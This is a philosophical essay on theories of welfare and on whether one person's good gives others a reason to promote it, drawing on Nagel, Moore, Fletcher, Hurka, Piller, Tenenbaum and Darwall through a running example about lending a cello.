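# Theories of Welfare and Reasons to Promote the Welfare of Others

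## Welfare, reasons and the step from one to the other

A theory of welfare is an account of what makes a person's life go well for her. Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" interchangeably to mean what is good for a person in itself, not only because of what it leads to. Pleasure, friendship and knowledge are the usual candidates, whereas money is good for most people only because of what they can do with it. Moral philosophers also ask whether, if something would make one person's life go better, anyone else has a reason to help her get it. A good theory of welfare might seem to answer this question too.

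Suppose that Ann has just retired and is thinking of learning the cello, and that playing it would be good for her. Ben, who has never met her, has an unused cello in his attic and sees a notice in the library from someone who wants to borrow one. Does the fact that playing would be good for Ann give Ben a reason to lend his cello?

Most people will probably say that Ben has at least a small reason. But he might also have reasons unrelated to Ann's good. He might enjoy being generous, want the attic cleared, or owe the librarian a favour. If we set those reasons aside, does Ann's good by itself give Ben a reason to do anything? If it does, is that because of what makes playing good for her, or because of some further fact about what people have reason to do for each other?

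### Welfare and reasons

The words "good for" distinguish welfare from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* observes that the serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Giving to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is still an open question. Scanlon's *The Status of Well-Being* (1996) makes a similar point about whole lives. Someone who gives up his own well-being for others may live a more valuable life because of it, but this would not be a sacrifice if the value of his life and his well-being were the same thing. This report calls something "simply good" when it is good without reference to anyone in particular.

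A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude, and it need not motivate anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who brings in a sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to the company motivates her but does not count in favour of the tax. The fall in child obesity does, whether or not she thinks about it. So Ben may have a reason to lend the cello even if that reason does not motivate him at all.

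Having a reason to do something is also weaker than having a duty to do it. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. What a person ought to do depends on how such reasons weigh up. If Ben's niece is starting lessons in the spring, he has some reason to lend the cello to Ann and a better one to keep it. Even if he has no reason to keep it, it is a further claim that he owes Ann the loan, or that she could complain if he didn't offer it. Many philosophers who believe in a duty to benefit others think it leaves people a lot of choice about when and whom to help. The question about Ben is only whether Ann's good gives him any reason at all to lend her the cello.

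The other distinction needed for this case comes from Nagel (1979), who took his terms from Derek Parfit. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, a reason is agent-relative if its general form includes "an essential reference to the person to whom it applies", and agent-neutral if it doesn't. For example, if anyone has a reason to do something because it would reduce the amount of wretchedness in the world, that reason is agent-neutral. If anyone has a reason to do something because it would be in his own interest, that reason is agent-relative. When an event is in Jones's interest and against Smith's, Jones has a reason to hope for it and Smith has, in Nagel's view, the same reason to hope that it never happens. The reason has the same general form for both men, but it supports opposite hopes because it refers to Jones's interest when applied to Jones and to Smith's when applied to Smith.

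In the lectures, Nagel insists that agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons are both objective, since someone other than the person who has them can understand them. "Agent-relative" can still sound like "subjective", a matter of how things look to Jones, and Nagel had used "subjective" and "objective" for the pair in earlier work. Smith can see that Jones has a reason to want the event, and might even think Jones foolish to ignore it, without sharing that reason. Likewise, Ben can agree that Ann has reason to take up the cello, and would be making a mistake to pass it by, without having any reason himself to want her to play. If playing had agent-neutral value, however, then in Nagel's words "anyone has reason to want it to happen", including Ben.

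The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's other entry on *Reasons for Action*, which is about this distinction, sets out the formal version that Nagel gave in 1970. Adapted to welfare, the two principles look like this:

- For every person p and every act A: if A will make *someone* better off, then p has a reason to promote A.
- For every person p and every act A: if A will make *p* better off, then p has a reason to promote A.

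The second principle is agent-relative only because of the "p" after the "if". Both principles apply to everyone. An egoist who thinks that each person has reason to look after himself and nobody else believes this of Ann, Ben, Jones and Smith as well as of himself. So if Ann's good gives Ann a reason, it doesn't follow by consistency that it gives everyone a reason. Consistency requires only that anyone in Ann's position has a reason like hers, and it doesn't settle whether her position is "someone's good is at stake" or "my good is at stake".

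"Promote" is used here in Nagel's broad sense, in which an act can promote an outcome by being necessary for it, even if it is not sufficient. Ben promotes Ann's playing by lending her the cello, though she still has to practise. A reason that is said to hold for everyone holds for everyone who is in a position to act on it. A neighbour with no cello to lend can have the same aim as Ben but be unable to act on it, and this does not make the aim agent-relative.

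### Three families of theory

What would make it true that playing is good for Ann? Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, following Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984).

Hedonists hold that a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. Playing is good for Ann so far as she enjoys it, less the sore fingers and the evenings of frustration. Suppose that she plays badly but her friends, out of kindness, tell her she plays beautifully. If she never finds out, and enjoys herself just as much, a hedonist would say that the deception makes her life no worse. Scanlon disagrees with this kind of verdict. He describes a man who is happy only because he mistakes artful deceivers for devoted friends, and thinks this makes the man's life worse for him. But he allows that a hedonist can deny this without contradiction. Philosophers also disagree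 about what pleasure is. Parfit doubts that quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy share any distinctive feeling, and suggests that pleasures are alike in being wanted by people while they are having them. On that view, if someone knows what both would be like and prefers an evening with *King Lear* to a party, the evening with *King Lear* is better for her, even if the party would have been more fun in the ordinary sense. This form of hedonism is quite close to the next family of theories.

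On a satisfaction account, welfare consists in getting what one desires or in being satisfied with one's life. On the desire version, playing well is good for Ann because she wants to play well. The flattery now makes a difference, since she wants to play well, not to believe that she does. Most desire theorists leave some desires out. Parfit imagines feeling sympathy for a sick stranger, wanting him cured, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, it is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's life go better, so he prefers a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. Others count only the desires that a person would have if she were well informed. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, describes the life-satisfaction version as the view that someone's life goes well to the degree that she judges it satisfactory and feels satisfied with it. The cello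 then matters to Ann's welfare through her verdict on her life as a whole, so it may not help her at all if nothing satisfies her.

On an objective-list account, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. Playing the cello well would develop Ann's abilities and bring her closer to something beautiful, so it would be good for her even if she had never wanted to play. Parfit lists being deceived among the bad things, so the account also implies that the flattery is bad for her. Objective-list accounts have more difficulty if Ann plays superbly but hates every minute. A defender can maintain that she is still better off in one respect, or can adopt a hybrid view, on which the items on the list benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them.

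The families can agree that something is good for a person and still disagree about why. Almost everyone thinks it is bad for Ann that her friends deceive her. A desire theorist thinks it is bad for her because she doesn't want it, whereas a list theorist thinks she doesn't want it because it is bad for her. So a theory of welfare has two parts, an inventory of what is good for people and an account of what makes those things good for them. The second part may matter more to Ben, because if he has a reason, it should presumably have something to do with why playing is good for Ann.

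### The argument

The step from Ann's good to Ben's reason can be written out:

1. Playing the cello is good for Ann.
2. If something is good for a person, everyone has some reason to promote her having it.
3. So everyone, Ben included, has some reason to promote Ann's playing the cello.

We can call line 2 the promotion premise. The argument is valid, and the three families of theory all explain when claims like line 1 are true. But if we replace line 2 with the premise that when something is good for a person, *she* has some reason to pursue it, line 1 is just as true as before on any of these theories, and it follows only that Ann has a reason. So we need a reason to accept the promotion premise over this agent-relative rival, and line 1 doesn't seem to provide one.

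Ben could have an excellent reason to lend the cello even if the promotion premise is the wrong account of that reason. In *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, Regan (2004) casts doubt on the claim that morality is concerned with advancing the well-being of individuals, which he thinks many people would regard as the first axiom of moral theory. He still accepts that each of us should be concerned, for its own sake, with what goes on in other people's lives. He asks whether this is best understood as an obligation to promote their well-being or as an obligation of some other kind.

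People sometimes say that a theory of welfare "grounds" the reasons others have to help. This could mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

It could mean that the theory *entails* the promotion premise, so that nobody could accept the theory and reject the premise without contradiction. This looks false of all three families. An egoist and a utilitarian can agree on every detail of hedonism, even though the egoist thinks each person ought to maximise her own welfare and the utilitarian thinks everyone ought to maximise the total. They could equally agree on a desire theory or a list. Even Nagel, who thinks the badness of pain gives anyone a reason to want it to stop, presents this as a normative claim and regards its denial as unreasonable but not inconsistent. Perhaps "good for Ann" already means, in part, something about what other people should want for her, in which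 case the egoist does contradict himself. But then the entailment comes from the meaning of "good for", and is equally available to hedonists and their rivals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and holds that a theory of well-being "in itself has no direct moral implications". Its example is someone who combines a highly élitist view of welfare with a strict liberal ban on interfering in other people's lives. The combination is coherent, but it only separates welfare from permission to interfere. A person could hold that everyone has some reason to promote Ann's good and also that nobody may force it on her. The egoist is a better example for separating welfare from reasons to promote the welfare of others.

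A weaker idea is that the theory *explains* the premise, in that whatever makes something good for Ann also gives Ben his reason. If Ann is in pain, what the pain is like may fully explain both why it is bad for her and why Ben should want it to stop. There may be no such direct explanation when she merely wants something, since it is far from obvious that a stranger's wanting a thing is a reason to get it for her. The theories might well differ on this test even though they do equally badly on the test of entailment. Entailing the premise does not guarantee explaining it, either. A theorist could add the promotion premise to his theory as an extra clause, and the enlarged theory would entail the premise without explaining why Ben should care.

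Finally, someone might mean only that the theory is *consistent* with the promotion premise. That is true of nearly any theory of welfare, so it is a weak ground for the premise. A conflict with the premise is more likely to come from a view about reasons. Suppose that all of a person's reasons depend on his own desires, so that the dancing at a party gives Ronnie a reason to go only because he wants to dance. If lending the cello would serve none of Ben's desires, then he has no reason to lend it, and the promotion premise is false. This is so whatever Ann's welfare consists in. Someone can think that knowledge is good for people whether or not they want it, and also that nobody has a reason to do anything except what serves his own desires.

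### Why the step looks automatic

The promotion premise rarely feels like an extra claim, and a common assumption that Scanlon describes largely explains why. People suppose that a single notion of well-being plays three roles. It guides a rational person's own choices, at least where only she is affected. Benefactors who care about her, for instance her parents or friends, should aim at it when they help her. And it is the basis for taking her interests into account in moral argument. People usually treat the first role as primary, and think well-being matters to benefactors and to morality because it matters to her. They also suppose that well-being is an input to moral thinking that moral assumptions have not already shaped.

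On that picture, anyone who has worked out what is good for Ann seems also to have worked out what a benefactor should aim at and what morality should count. Scanlon denies that any one notion fills all three roles. Even if one did, it would still be unclear whether Ben, a stranger, has any reason to be concerned about Ann. The benefactor Scanlon describes is already concerned about the person he helps. Similarly, Ann's sister, who loves her, can use a theory of welfare to work out what to want for her.

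A utilitarian can answer Ben that the moral point of view is, as Scanlon describes the utilitarian account, that of a benefactor who is impartially concerned with everyone. If Ben has that concern, he has a reason to lend the cello, because "everyone" includes Ann. But his reason depends on the impartial concern, and a person could know everything about pleasure, desire or the goods on the list without having been given any argument for that concern.

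## "Good for someone" and "good"

We may be able to derive the promotion premise from the meaning of "good for Ann". If playing the cello is good for Ann, it may follow that it is simply good that she plays. Ben would then have as much reason to want her to play as she does. G. E. Moore argued along these lines in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Later accounts of how "good for" relates to "good" mostly either develop his view or try to avoid it.

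### Moore's argument

Moore was attacking egoism, and in particular Henry Sidgwick's view that it is rational for a person to make his own happiness his ultimate end. Moore asks what such a person could mean by "my own good". His argument, in section 59 of the book, goes roughly like this:

1. When I get something good, what belongs to me is the thing, or my having it. Its goodness does not belong to me.
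2. So "my own good" can only mean something that is mine and whose being mine is simply good.
3. The only reason I can have for aiming at my own good is that it is simply good that I have it.
4. If it is simply good that I have it, everyone else has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do.
5. So whatever reason I have to aim at my own good, everyone else has too.

Moore, who uses "absolutely" where this report uses "simply", thinks that goodness cannot be private to one person "any more than a thing can exist privately or for one person only". He concludes that egoists contradict themselves. They say that Ann ought to aim only at her own happiness and Ben only at his. For Moore, this implies that Ann's happiness is the only good thing and that Ben's happiness is also the only good thing.

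If Moore's argument works, it establishes the promotion premise in a stronger form than we need. The premise implies that Ben has *some* reason to promote Ann's playing, but Moore's argument implies that he has as much reason as Ann does, which many people who accept the premise would deny.

The second step is doubtful. Goodness may not be something anyone can own, but "for me" need not indicate ownership. "Good for" might express a relation, as "fits" does. If a coat fits Ann, we don't conclude that it fits absolutely and happens to be hers. Piller (2014), in *What Is Goodness Good For?*, tests Moore's reading on a contest in which your winning the prize is also my losing it. If your winning is simply good, I ought to aim at it as well. If the good thing is only that somebody wins, we could both get what we are after by making sure that the prize is handed out. But people who enter contests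 want neither of these things. A Moorean might reply that competitors are mistaken about what they have reason to want, but would need another argument for this, since the analysis of "my own good" was supposed to show it.

Sidgwick's definition of "good" gives egoists a different way to avoid contradiction. Hurka (2020) explains in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’* that Moore thought goodness was unanalysable, and it is hard to see how an unanalysable property could be relative to one person. But Sidgwick took "good" to mean what one ought to desire, so something can be good relative to Ann if she, and perhaps only she, has reason to desire it. An egoist can then consistently say that each person's pleasure is the one thing that is good relative to that person. However, this definition doesn't tell us what welfare is. The happiness of Ann's child may be good relative to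 Ann, because she has special reason to want it, without being part of her own welfare.

Even if Ann's playing is simply good, it takes a small further step to show that Ben has a reason to promote it. Hurka treats the claim that we ought to promote what is simply good as a substantive one. If "simply good" just means "what everyone has reason to desire", we still need a principle about taking effective means to one's ends, because a reason to desire something is not a reason to act. This principle is easy to accept, but it is not part of any theory of welfare.

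### Goodness located in a life

The most careful recent version of Moore's idea comes from Fletcher (2012), in *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*. He begins with a problem for the simple formula "good and mine". If I come to own a beautiful vase, the vase is good and it is mine, but the vase itself is not part of my welfare. So Fletcher proposes that something is non-instrumentally good for a person if and only if:

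- it is non-instrumentally good;
- it has properties that give her, or would give her, agent-relative reasons to desire it for its own sake; and
- it is essentially related to her.

Something is essentially related to Ann if it cannot exist without her, cannot outlast her, and could not have been the case without being hers. Her pleasure in playing the cello passes this test. If Ben had kept the cello and learned to play it, he might have had a similar pleasure, but it would not have been Ann's. The cello and the vase both fail the test. A friendship passes it for both friends, and so is good for both if it meets the other conditions.

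The condition about reasons to desire excludes some things that are good and belong to a person's life but don't benefit him. Some retributivists believe it is good in itself that a guilty man receives the punishment he deserves. The punishment is part of his life, but he has no agent-relative reason to want it, so Fletcher can deny that it is good for him. The words "would give" allow the account to cover infants, who can be well or badly off before they can want things for reasons.

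The agent-relative reasons in Fletcher's analysis are Ann's rather than Ben's, and they are reasons for attitudes such as desire and preference. Fletcher deliberately leaves promotion out, so that the analysis is compatible with the view that all reasons to promote welfare are agent-neutral. It is also compatible with rejecting that view, because he takes no position on how value and reasons to act are connected. If we add that everyone has some reason to promote whatever is simply good, the promotion premise follows, but only because the analysis requires the thing to be simply good. Ben would have the same reason without the other two conditions, which make Ann's pleasure good *for Ann*.

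Regan, who follows Moore here, thinks this makes "good for" pointless. Once we know that a state is simply good, it adds nothing to say that it is good for Abel and that it is simply good for Abel to have what is good for him. Fletcher replies that this argument assumes simple goodness alone explains all our reasons. A parent who can bring about an equal good for either her child or a distant stranger may have a stronger reason to help her child, partly because the good would be in the child's life. This seems right, but the parent's reason is stronger because the child is hers. Ben has no such tie to Ann, so his reason still seems to come from simple goodness alone.

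Fletcher's fallback is to compare "good for" with "wrong". Some philosophers think that an action's wrongness consists in the balance of other reasons being against it, and is not a further reason against it. "Wrong" could still be a normative term on this view, and "good for" might be normative in the same way, without itself giving anyone a reason. This lets Fletcher keep the locative analysis, but only by conceding Regan's point about where Ben's reason comes from.

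### Is "good for" redundant?

Hurka thinks philosophers have been wrong to treat "good for" as expressing a distinctive kind of value. He argues that the phrase is always either merely descriptive or a version of "simply good" with some description added.

The descriptive uses are common. "The tax cut was good for the rich" may mean only that the rich got more money. If "good for Ann" meant only "fulfils a desire of Ann's", we could agree that playing is good for her and still deny that anyone, including Ann, has any reason to care. The reductive uses are like Fletcher's or simpler. For example, something might be good for Ann if it is simply good, is a state of her, and is good because it pleases her or gives her what she wants. This would explain why the serenity of a Vermeer is not good for the painting, which doesn't want or enjoy anything.

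To show that nothing is missing, Hurka compares two hedonists. One says that we ought to promote what is simply good, that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. The other says that we ought to promote what is simply good, and that only pleasure is simply good. Both would have us do the same things on the same basis, so it is unclear what the first hedonist gains by mentioning what is good for individuals.

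The usual answer is that "good for" is relational, unlike "good". Hurka replies that this could mean two things. The first is that what *makes* something good for Ann must be a relation to her, for instance that she wants it or that it suits her abilities. That is true, but simple goodness can also depend on relations. Knowledge, which many people think is simply good, is partly a relation between a belief and the world. The second is that the value itself is relational, not just its basis. Hurka can't find anyone who explains what this would mean without appealing to what Ann believes is good or what she has special reason to want.

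Richard Kraut, who would like to do without simple goodness, thinks that "good for" keeps our attention on people. He imagines a mathematician who teaches her son mathematics because she wants the subject to flourish, not because it will do him any good. Her attitude is chilly, and Kraut blames simple goodness for it. But as Hurka points out, a believer in simple goodness can criticise her too, by saying that the flourishing of mathematics has no value in itself or that her son's enjoyment has more.

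Hurka also has a positive argument. Suppose that Carl would benefit from the cello as well, so that lending it to Ann is better for Ann and lending it to Carl is better for Carl. Ben cannot compare the outcomes using these two facts alone. He needs a notion of "better" that doesn't mean better for Ann or better for Carl. Any view that isn't egoistic must make comparisons like this, so Hurka concludes that it needs a neutral concept, and that "good for" then adds nothing.

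Ben seems to need a neutral comparison. But the conclusion that "good for" adds nothing follows only if "good for" and "simply good" apply to the same things for the same reasons, as they do for the two hedonists. If something could be good for a person without being good in any other way, we would have a use for both terms.

### Putting "good for" first

Piller reverses Moore's order of explanation. He thinks that when we call pleasure good, we are generalising. Ann's pleasure is good for Ann, Ben's is good for Ben, and the two pleasures need not share a further property of goodness. He takes "good for" to express an ordinary relation of benefiting, which also holds between water and plants and between oil and engines.

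This avoids Regan's complaint, since "good for" no longer contains "good". But it also means that one thing can be good for another without giving anyone a reason to promote it. Not washing your hands is good for the spread of bacteria, but nobody has a reason to help bacteria spread. Piller accepts this, and says that the normative force of any claim that something is good for X "needs to be earned".

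Piller considers two explanations of how Ann's good could give others a reason to promote it. Joseph Raz holds that people's well-being is worth promoting because people are valuable in themselves. This would give everyone, including Ben, a reason to promote Ann's good. Piller objects that it is hard to understand the claim that a person is better than a cat, unless it means that we ought to favour the person when we can benefit only one of them. In that case, the claim doesn't explain why we ought to. He prefers Harry Frankfurt's view, on which things become important to us because we care about them. If Ben cares about Ann, her good gives him a reason. Piller adds that a person may have a reason because he *ought* to care, even if he doesn't. If everyone ought to care about everyone, the promotion premise is true because of what people ought to care about, not because of what benefiting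 is.

Piller also tries to make neutral comparisons without an independent notion of simple goodness. He thinks we can say it is better that one person loses his umbrella than that another loses her arm, because losing an arm would be worse for any normal person and because we are committed to being impartial. The example is convincing, but he admits that the principle behind it is a substantial moral one. He relies on impartiality to make the neutral comparisons that Hurka made using simple goodness. It's also harder to see how the method would help Ben choose between Ann and Carl, since there may be no general truth about how much the cello is worth to a normal person.

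Christine Korsgaard, in *On Having a Good* (2014), also treats "good for" as more basic than "good". She doubts that those who start with impersonal goods, and say that a pleasure is good for Ann only because she has it, can explain what "having" it consists in. She starts instead with creatures that have a good, meaning those for whom things can go well or badly, and holds that everything good is good for someone. Fletcher's tests for essential relatedness don't answer her doubt, because Ann's blood pressure passes them as well as her pleasure does. The tests identify whose state it is but don't explain why it should matter to Ann. For Korsgaard, whether it should matter to anyone else is a separate question, about whether people can share reasons.

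In *Good and Good For*, Tenenbaum takes a quite different approach, keeping simple goodness as the only real value and explaining "good for" by how things appear. On his account, something is good for Ann if it persistently contributes to making the actual state of affairs appear better to her than it otherwise would. The model is a visual illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them. Tenenbaum describes a man, Jerzy, who goes without an expensive anaesthetic at the dentist so that he can spend the money on his sick wife. Jerzy is convinced that this is for the best, but during the drilling it keeps seeming to him that nothing could be worse than the pain, so having no anaesthetic is bad for him.

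If Tenenbaum is right, the fact that something is good for Ann does not by itself give Ben a reason, just as the lines' looking unequal gives us no reason to think they are. Tenenbaum can still say that Ben has reason to spare her pain, because a state in which everything looks bad may itself be simply bad. The account explains temptation well but fits other cases less well. Piller objects that eating broccoli or giving up smoking may be good for someone even if it never looks good to them.

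### The dilemma

Regan illustrates the general problem by asking why Abel's good should make any claim on Cain. If "good for Abel" means "good, and occurring in Abel's life", then Abel's good may well make a claim on Cain, but only because it is good. If the phrase means something else, the "for" seems to make the value itself relative to Abel, and such a value does not seem to be Cain's concern.

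Support for the promotion premise depends on whether "good for" contains "good". If it does, Ben's agent-neutral reason comes from simple goodness. A theory of welfare might include the claim that pleasure is simply good, but that is a claim about value in general, and the parts of the theory that tie the pleasure to Ann don't contribute to Ben's reason. If "good for" is a separate relation, a theory of welfare can specify when it holds, but a further argument is needed to show that it gives a reason to people who don't stand in it.

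Regan thinks that this second option rules out any claim on Cain, and Hurka agrees that a relativised value should ground only relativised reasons. Their view seems too strong. If a medicine is lethal for Ann but harmless to everyone else, its lethality is relative to her, yet everyone has a reason not to give it to her. So a relation to one person can give everyone a reason. But the example doesn't show that benefiting is such a relation, since we find the example obvious because we already think that everyone has a reason not to kill Ann.

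### A cruel pleasure and a miserable achievement

Fletcher discusses a case from Fred Feldman in which a man who hates children sets off a bomb in a playground and greatly enjoys watching the result. Let us add that the man is now in prison and that his guard could let him watch a recording of the explosion, which he would also greatly enjoy. Nobody else would ever know. Does the guard have any reason at all to show it to him?

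Most people would say no. If "good for" contains "good", one way to agree is to deny that such a pleasure is good, and so deny that it is good for the man. Philippa Foot similarly claims that the accomplices of two serial killers did not benefit the killers by helping them. But this settles a question about the man's welfare by appeal to simple goodness, and hedonists will think it gets his welfare wrong. Fletcher's other suggestion is that the thing need only be good in some respect. The pleasure can then be good for the man, but if everyone has some reason to promote what is good in some respect, the guard has a reason to show him the recording, even if other reasons heavily outweigh it.

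If "good for" is a separate relation, we can say both that the recording would benefit the man and that the guard has no reason to show it. We then have to reject the promotion premise or restrict it, perhaps to pleasures that are not cruel. The restriction may be sensible, but it is a view about which benefits other people have reason to promote, and hedonists who agree about the man's welfare could disagree about it.

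Tenenbaum gives a reason to take seriously the idea that the man benefits. In one case, Matty murders her rich husband, frames somebody else, and retires to a tropical paradise. We think this unfair partly because things are going so well *for her*. If her pleasures weren't good for her, it would be harder to say what she has got away with. The case suggests that someone can be well off without deserving it, though it doesn't quite settle the question about the prisoner, since Matty enjoys her money and not her husband's death.

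The opposite case is Tenenbaum's Teresa, who gives up a career in music to help the poor. She has just rescued a group of children from a cave, but she has many broken bones and can get no treatment. It would be absurd for a friend to congratulate her on how well her life is going. Yet her achievement is good, it is essentially hers, and she surely has reason to want it, so it seems to be good for her on the locative analysis. Fletcher can say, as he does about the virtue of self-sacrificing people, that it is good for her in one respect but that her losses leave her worse off overall. But if the achievement counts towards her welfare in proportion to its simple goodness, a great enough rescue would make the friend's congratulations correct.

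Hurka could avoid this by distinguishing goods that improve a person's life from goods that improve only some larger whole. His example is a new theorem, which Nagel thinks is valuable even if few people ever understand it. The value is in humanity having the proof, so it doesn't matter who finds it, and finding it may not make the mathematician's own life better.

Suppose a mathematician is making herself miserable over a proof. Her neighbour could bring her the papers she needs to finish it, or persuade her to take a holiday, which would make her happier but end the work. If Nagel is right about theorems, the neighbour has a reason to bring the papers, and he can see this without a theory of her welfare. His reason to suggest the holiday, by contrast, seems to be about her. If he is fond of her, that easily explains the reason. Otherwise, either her happiness is simply good, or there is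 some other reason why he should care that it is good for her.

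## Welfare as what one should want for someone one cares about

Some philosophers define what is good for Ann by what other people have reason to want for her. If they are right, a reason for Ben may be part of what we mean by saying that playing the cello is good for Ann, and the promotion premise would need no separate defence.

The best-known definition of this kind is Stephen Darwall's "rational care" theory. *Welfare and Rational Care* (Darwall 2002) argues that a person's good differs from what she values or prefers, even when she does so rationally. According to the definition, which Dye quotes in his review of the book, to be good for a person is to be something that others should want her to have for her own sake, which Darwall explains as insofar as they care about her. "Should" here means that the desire makes sense or is justified, not that anyone has a duty to have it.

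### Why care, and not the person's own desires

Suppose that Ann becomes depressed and no longer wants to play the cello, or to do much of anything. When her sister tells her that playing would be good for her, Ann says that it probably would be, but that she isn't worth the trouble.

A simple desire theory has difficulty with this, because Ann has lost the desire that was supposed to make playing good for her. If we say instead that something is good for Ann when she has reason to want it, whether or not she does, then she contradicts herself by accepting that playing would be good for her and denying that she has any reason to bother. Her remark is sad, and false if she is worth the trouble, but it doesn't seem contradictory. Darwall's definition explains why, since Ann and her sister agree about what someone who cared about Ann should want for her, but disagree about whether anyone, including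 Ann, should care about her.

Definitions based on a person's own reasons are also too broad. Sidgwick's definition of "good" covered the happiness of Ann's child as well as Ann's own welfare. Fletcher (2010), in *Resisting buck-passing accounts of prudential value*, raises the same problem for John Skorupski's proposal that a person's good is whatever there is sufficient reason for her to desire. Appealing to what a better-informed Ann would want doesn't solve this problem. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. He allowed that this might include the well-being of others, and so didn't offer it as an account of welfare.

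If Ann's own good gives her reasons of a special kind, we need to say what kind without relying on the idea of welfare. Calling them reasons of self-interest relies on that idea, because a reason is one of self-interest only if it concerns what is good for the person. We could instead call them especially strong reasons, but Fletcher points out that a father may have as much reason to promote his child's pleasure as his own, and his child's pleasure would then count as good for him.

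Sidgwick tried to solve the problem by asking what a person would reasonably desire if she considered her own existence alone. On one reading, we imagine a world with nobody else in it. Ann could not have friends there, so friendship could not be part of her welfare. On another reading, we ask what she has reason to want for herself. Fletcher objects that some people with mental disabilities cannot form the relevant attitudes, and that this inability may be part of what is bad for them. Darwall's theory does better here, since it depends on what somebody else could reasonably want for such a person.

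### A reason for everyone?

Ben doesn't care about Ann. If the definition concerns only what people who care about her should want, it may seem to have no bearing on him.

Darwall rejects this reading. If caring about Ann were what gave her sister a reason, the reason would disappear as soon as her sister stopped caring. He thinks that the reason depends instead on something that her sister accepts in caring about her, namely that Ann is worth caring for. We could compare this to a weather forecast. Insofar as you believe that it will rain, you should take an umbrella. But if it will in fact rain, you have a reason to take one whether you believe it or not. Similarly, if Ann is in fact worth caring for, Ben has a reason to want what is good for her even if he has never given her a thought. We can set this out as an argument:

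1. Playing the cello is something one should want for Ann insofar as one cares for her.
2. Ann is worth caring for.
3. So everyone, Ben included, has some reason to want Ann to play.

Given Darwall's definition, line 1 just restates the claim that playing is good for Ann. We also need a principle that connects reasons to want something with reasons to promote it, but line 2 is the substantial addition.

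According to the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, most philosophers have assumed that a person's welfare is what she has a distinctive reason to pursue. Darwall thinks the reasons are agent-neutral, and that Ann's reason to care about her own good has the same source as everyone else's reason to care about it, which is that she matters, as any person does. This fits what her sister might say to her in the winter, since "You matter" seems a better answer to Ann's remark than "It's in your interest", which Ann has already conceded.

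It would be surprising, though, if Ann had no more reason than Ben to look after her own life. Darwall could say that she has additional, agent-relative reasons, perhaps because she is the one who has to live that life. But these reasons would come from her relation to herself, and the definition of welfare would not explain them.

The definition doesn't refute the egoist either. He can agree that playing is what one should want for Ann insofar as one cares for her, but say that each person is worth caring for only from her own point of view. Darwall can reply that the worth of persons isn't relative in this way. This may well be true, but it is a claim about persons, not about what benefits them.

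### Objections to the definition

In *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care*, one of three responses to the book that *Utilitas* published in 2006, James Griffin doubts that there is a single notion to define. Darwall treats "good", "interest", "well-being", "benefit" and "eudaimonia" as synonyms, and in his reply insists that "welfare" and "good for" label the same concept. If Griffin's doubt is justified, the definition might fit what guides a carer who wants to benefit someone, but not what a person aims at when she tries to live well. Scanlon similarly suspects that no single notion of well-being plays all the roles we give it.

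Wolf (2006), in *Deconstructing welfare*, distinguishes two accounts in Darwall's book. The first, the rational care theory, is a metaethical account of what it is for something to be good for someone. The second is a normative account of what sort of life is good for people, which Darwall thinks involves activities whose worth they appreciate. Darwall regards the two as logically independent, so hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists could all accept the rational care theory and still disagree about what we should want for the people we care about.

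The third critic, Joseph Raz, shares much of Darwall's view of the good life. In *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006) he agrees that a life can be good for someone without being the life she thinks is good for her. But he also discusses a difficulty that Fletcher presses, which is that people who care about someone can have reason to want things for him that aren't good for him. Suppose a man knocks down a cyclist and drives away, and his mother finds out. She has reason to want him to confess, even if confessing would only make his life worse. If she should want this for him insofar as she cares about him, the definition implies that confessing is good for him.

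Darwall could reply that the mother wants this for the cyclist's sake, or because it is right, not for her son's sake. That seems correct in some cases. In others, she might say she wants her son to be an honest man for his own sake. Darwall could then say that honesty is good for him, but Fletcher thinks our reasons to want people to be virtuous don't depend on whether virtue benefits them.

Fletcher's more serious objection is that the definition is circular. If caring for Ann just is wanting what is good for her, then Darwall has told us only that what is good for Ann is what someone who wants what is good for her should want. Darwall replies that care also includes a range of emotional dispositions, and that we can want a person's good on a whim, without any concern for her. But the definition is still circular if wanting her good is an essential part of caring, and Fletcher thinks it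 clearly is, because nobody could intelligibly claim to care about Ann while wishing only that she suffered.

Darwall's other reply is that we needn't define care if it is a psychological natural kind, just as people could talk about water and investigate it before they knew what it was made of. Fletcher answers that we still have to tell care apart from similar states, such as empathy. A vengeful person may vividly imagine what his enemy is going through, and enjoy it. Fletcher thinks that to explain how this differs from care, we have to say that a carer imagines these things out of concern for the other person's good.

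I don't think Fletcher's circularity objection settles the matter, because we learn to recognise care from examples, such as a parent at a child's sickbed, and might be able to go on recognising it without a definition. Even if Fletcher is right, the circularity would show only that Darwall hasn't told us what welfare is. Welfare and care could still be connected, and the argument about Ben needs only that connection and the claim that Ann is worth caring for.

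Some philosophers, including Kraut, also think that Darwall gets the order of explanation wrong. They think Ann's sister should want her to play *because* it would be good for her. Darwall's theory is a buck-passing account. On such an account, the reasons to want Ann to play come from features of playing, such as that it would absorb her and get her out of the house, and not from its value. Playing is good for her because these features give people who care about her reasons to want it. Fletcher sets Kraut's objection aside, since a buck-passer would deny its starting point. The buck-passing view is attractive for our purposes because it allows the same features to explain both why playing is good for Ann and why Ben should want it for her, provided that he should want anything for her.

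### Wanting something for someone's sake

In *For Kevin's Sake*, Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that an object's value for a person consists in reasons to favour the object for its own sake, for that person's sake. This definition doesn't mention care. "Favour" covers whatever positive response suits the object, such as wanting or cherishing it. The second "sake" distinguishes value for a person from simple value. There is reason to favour Ann's playing for its own sake if it is simply good, and reason to favour it for her sake too if it is also good for her.

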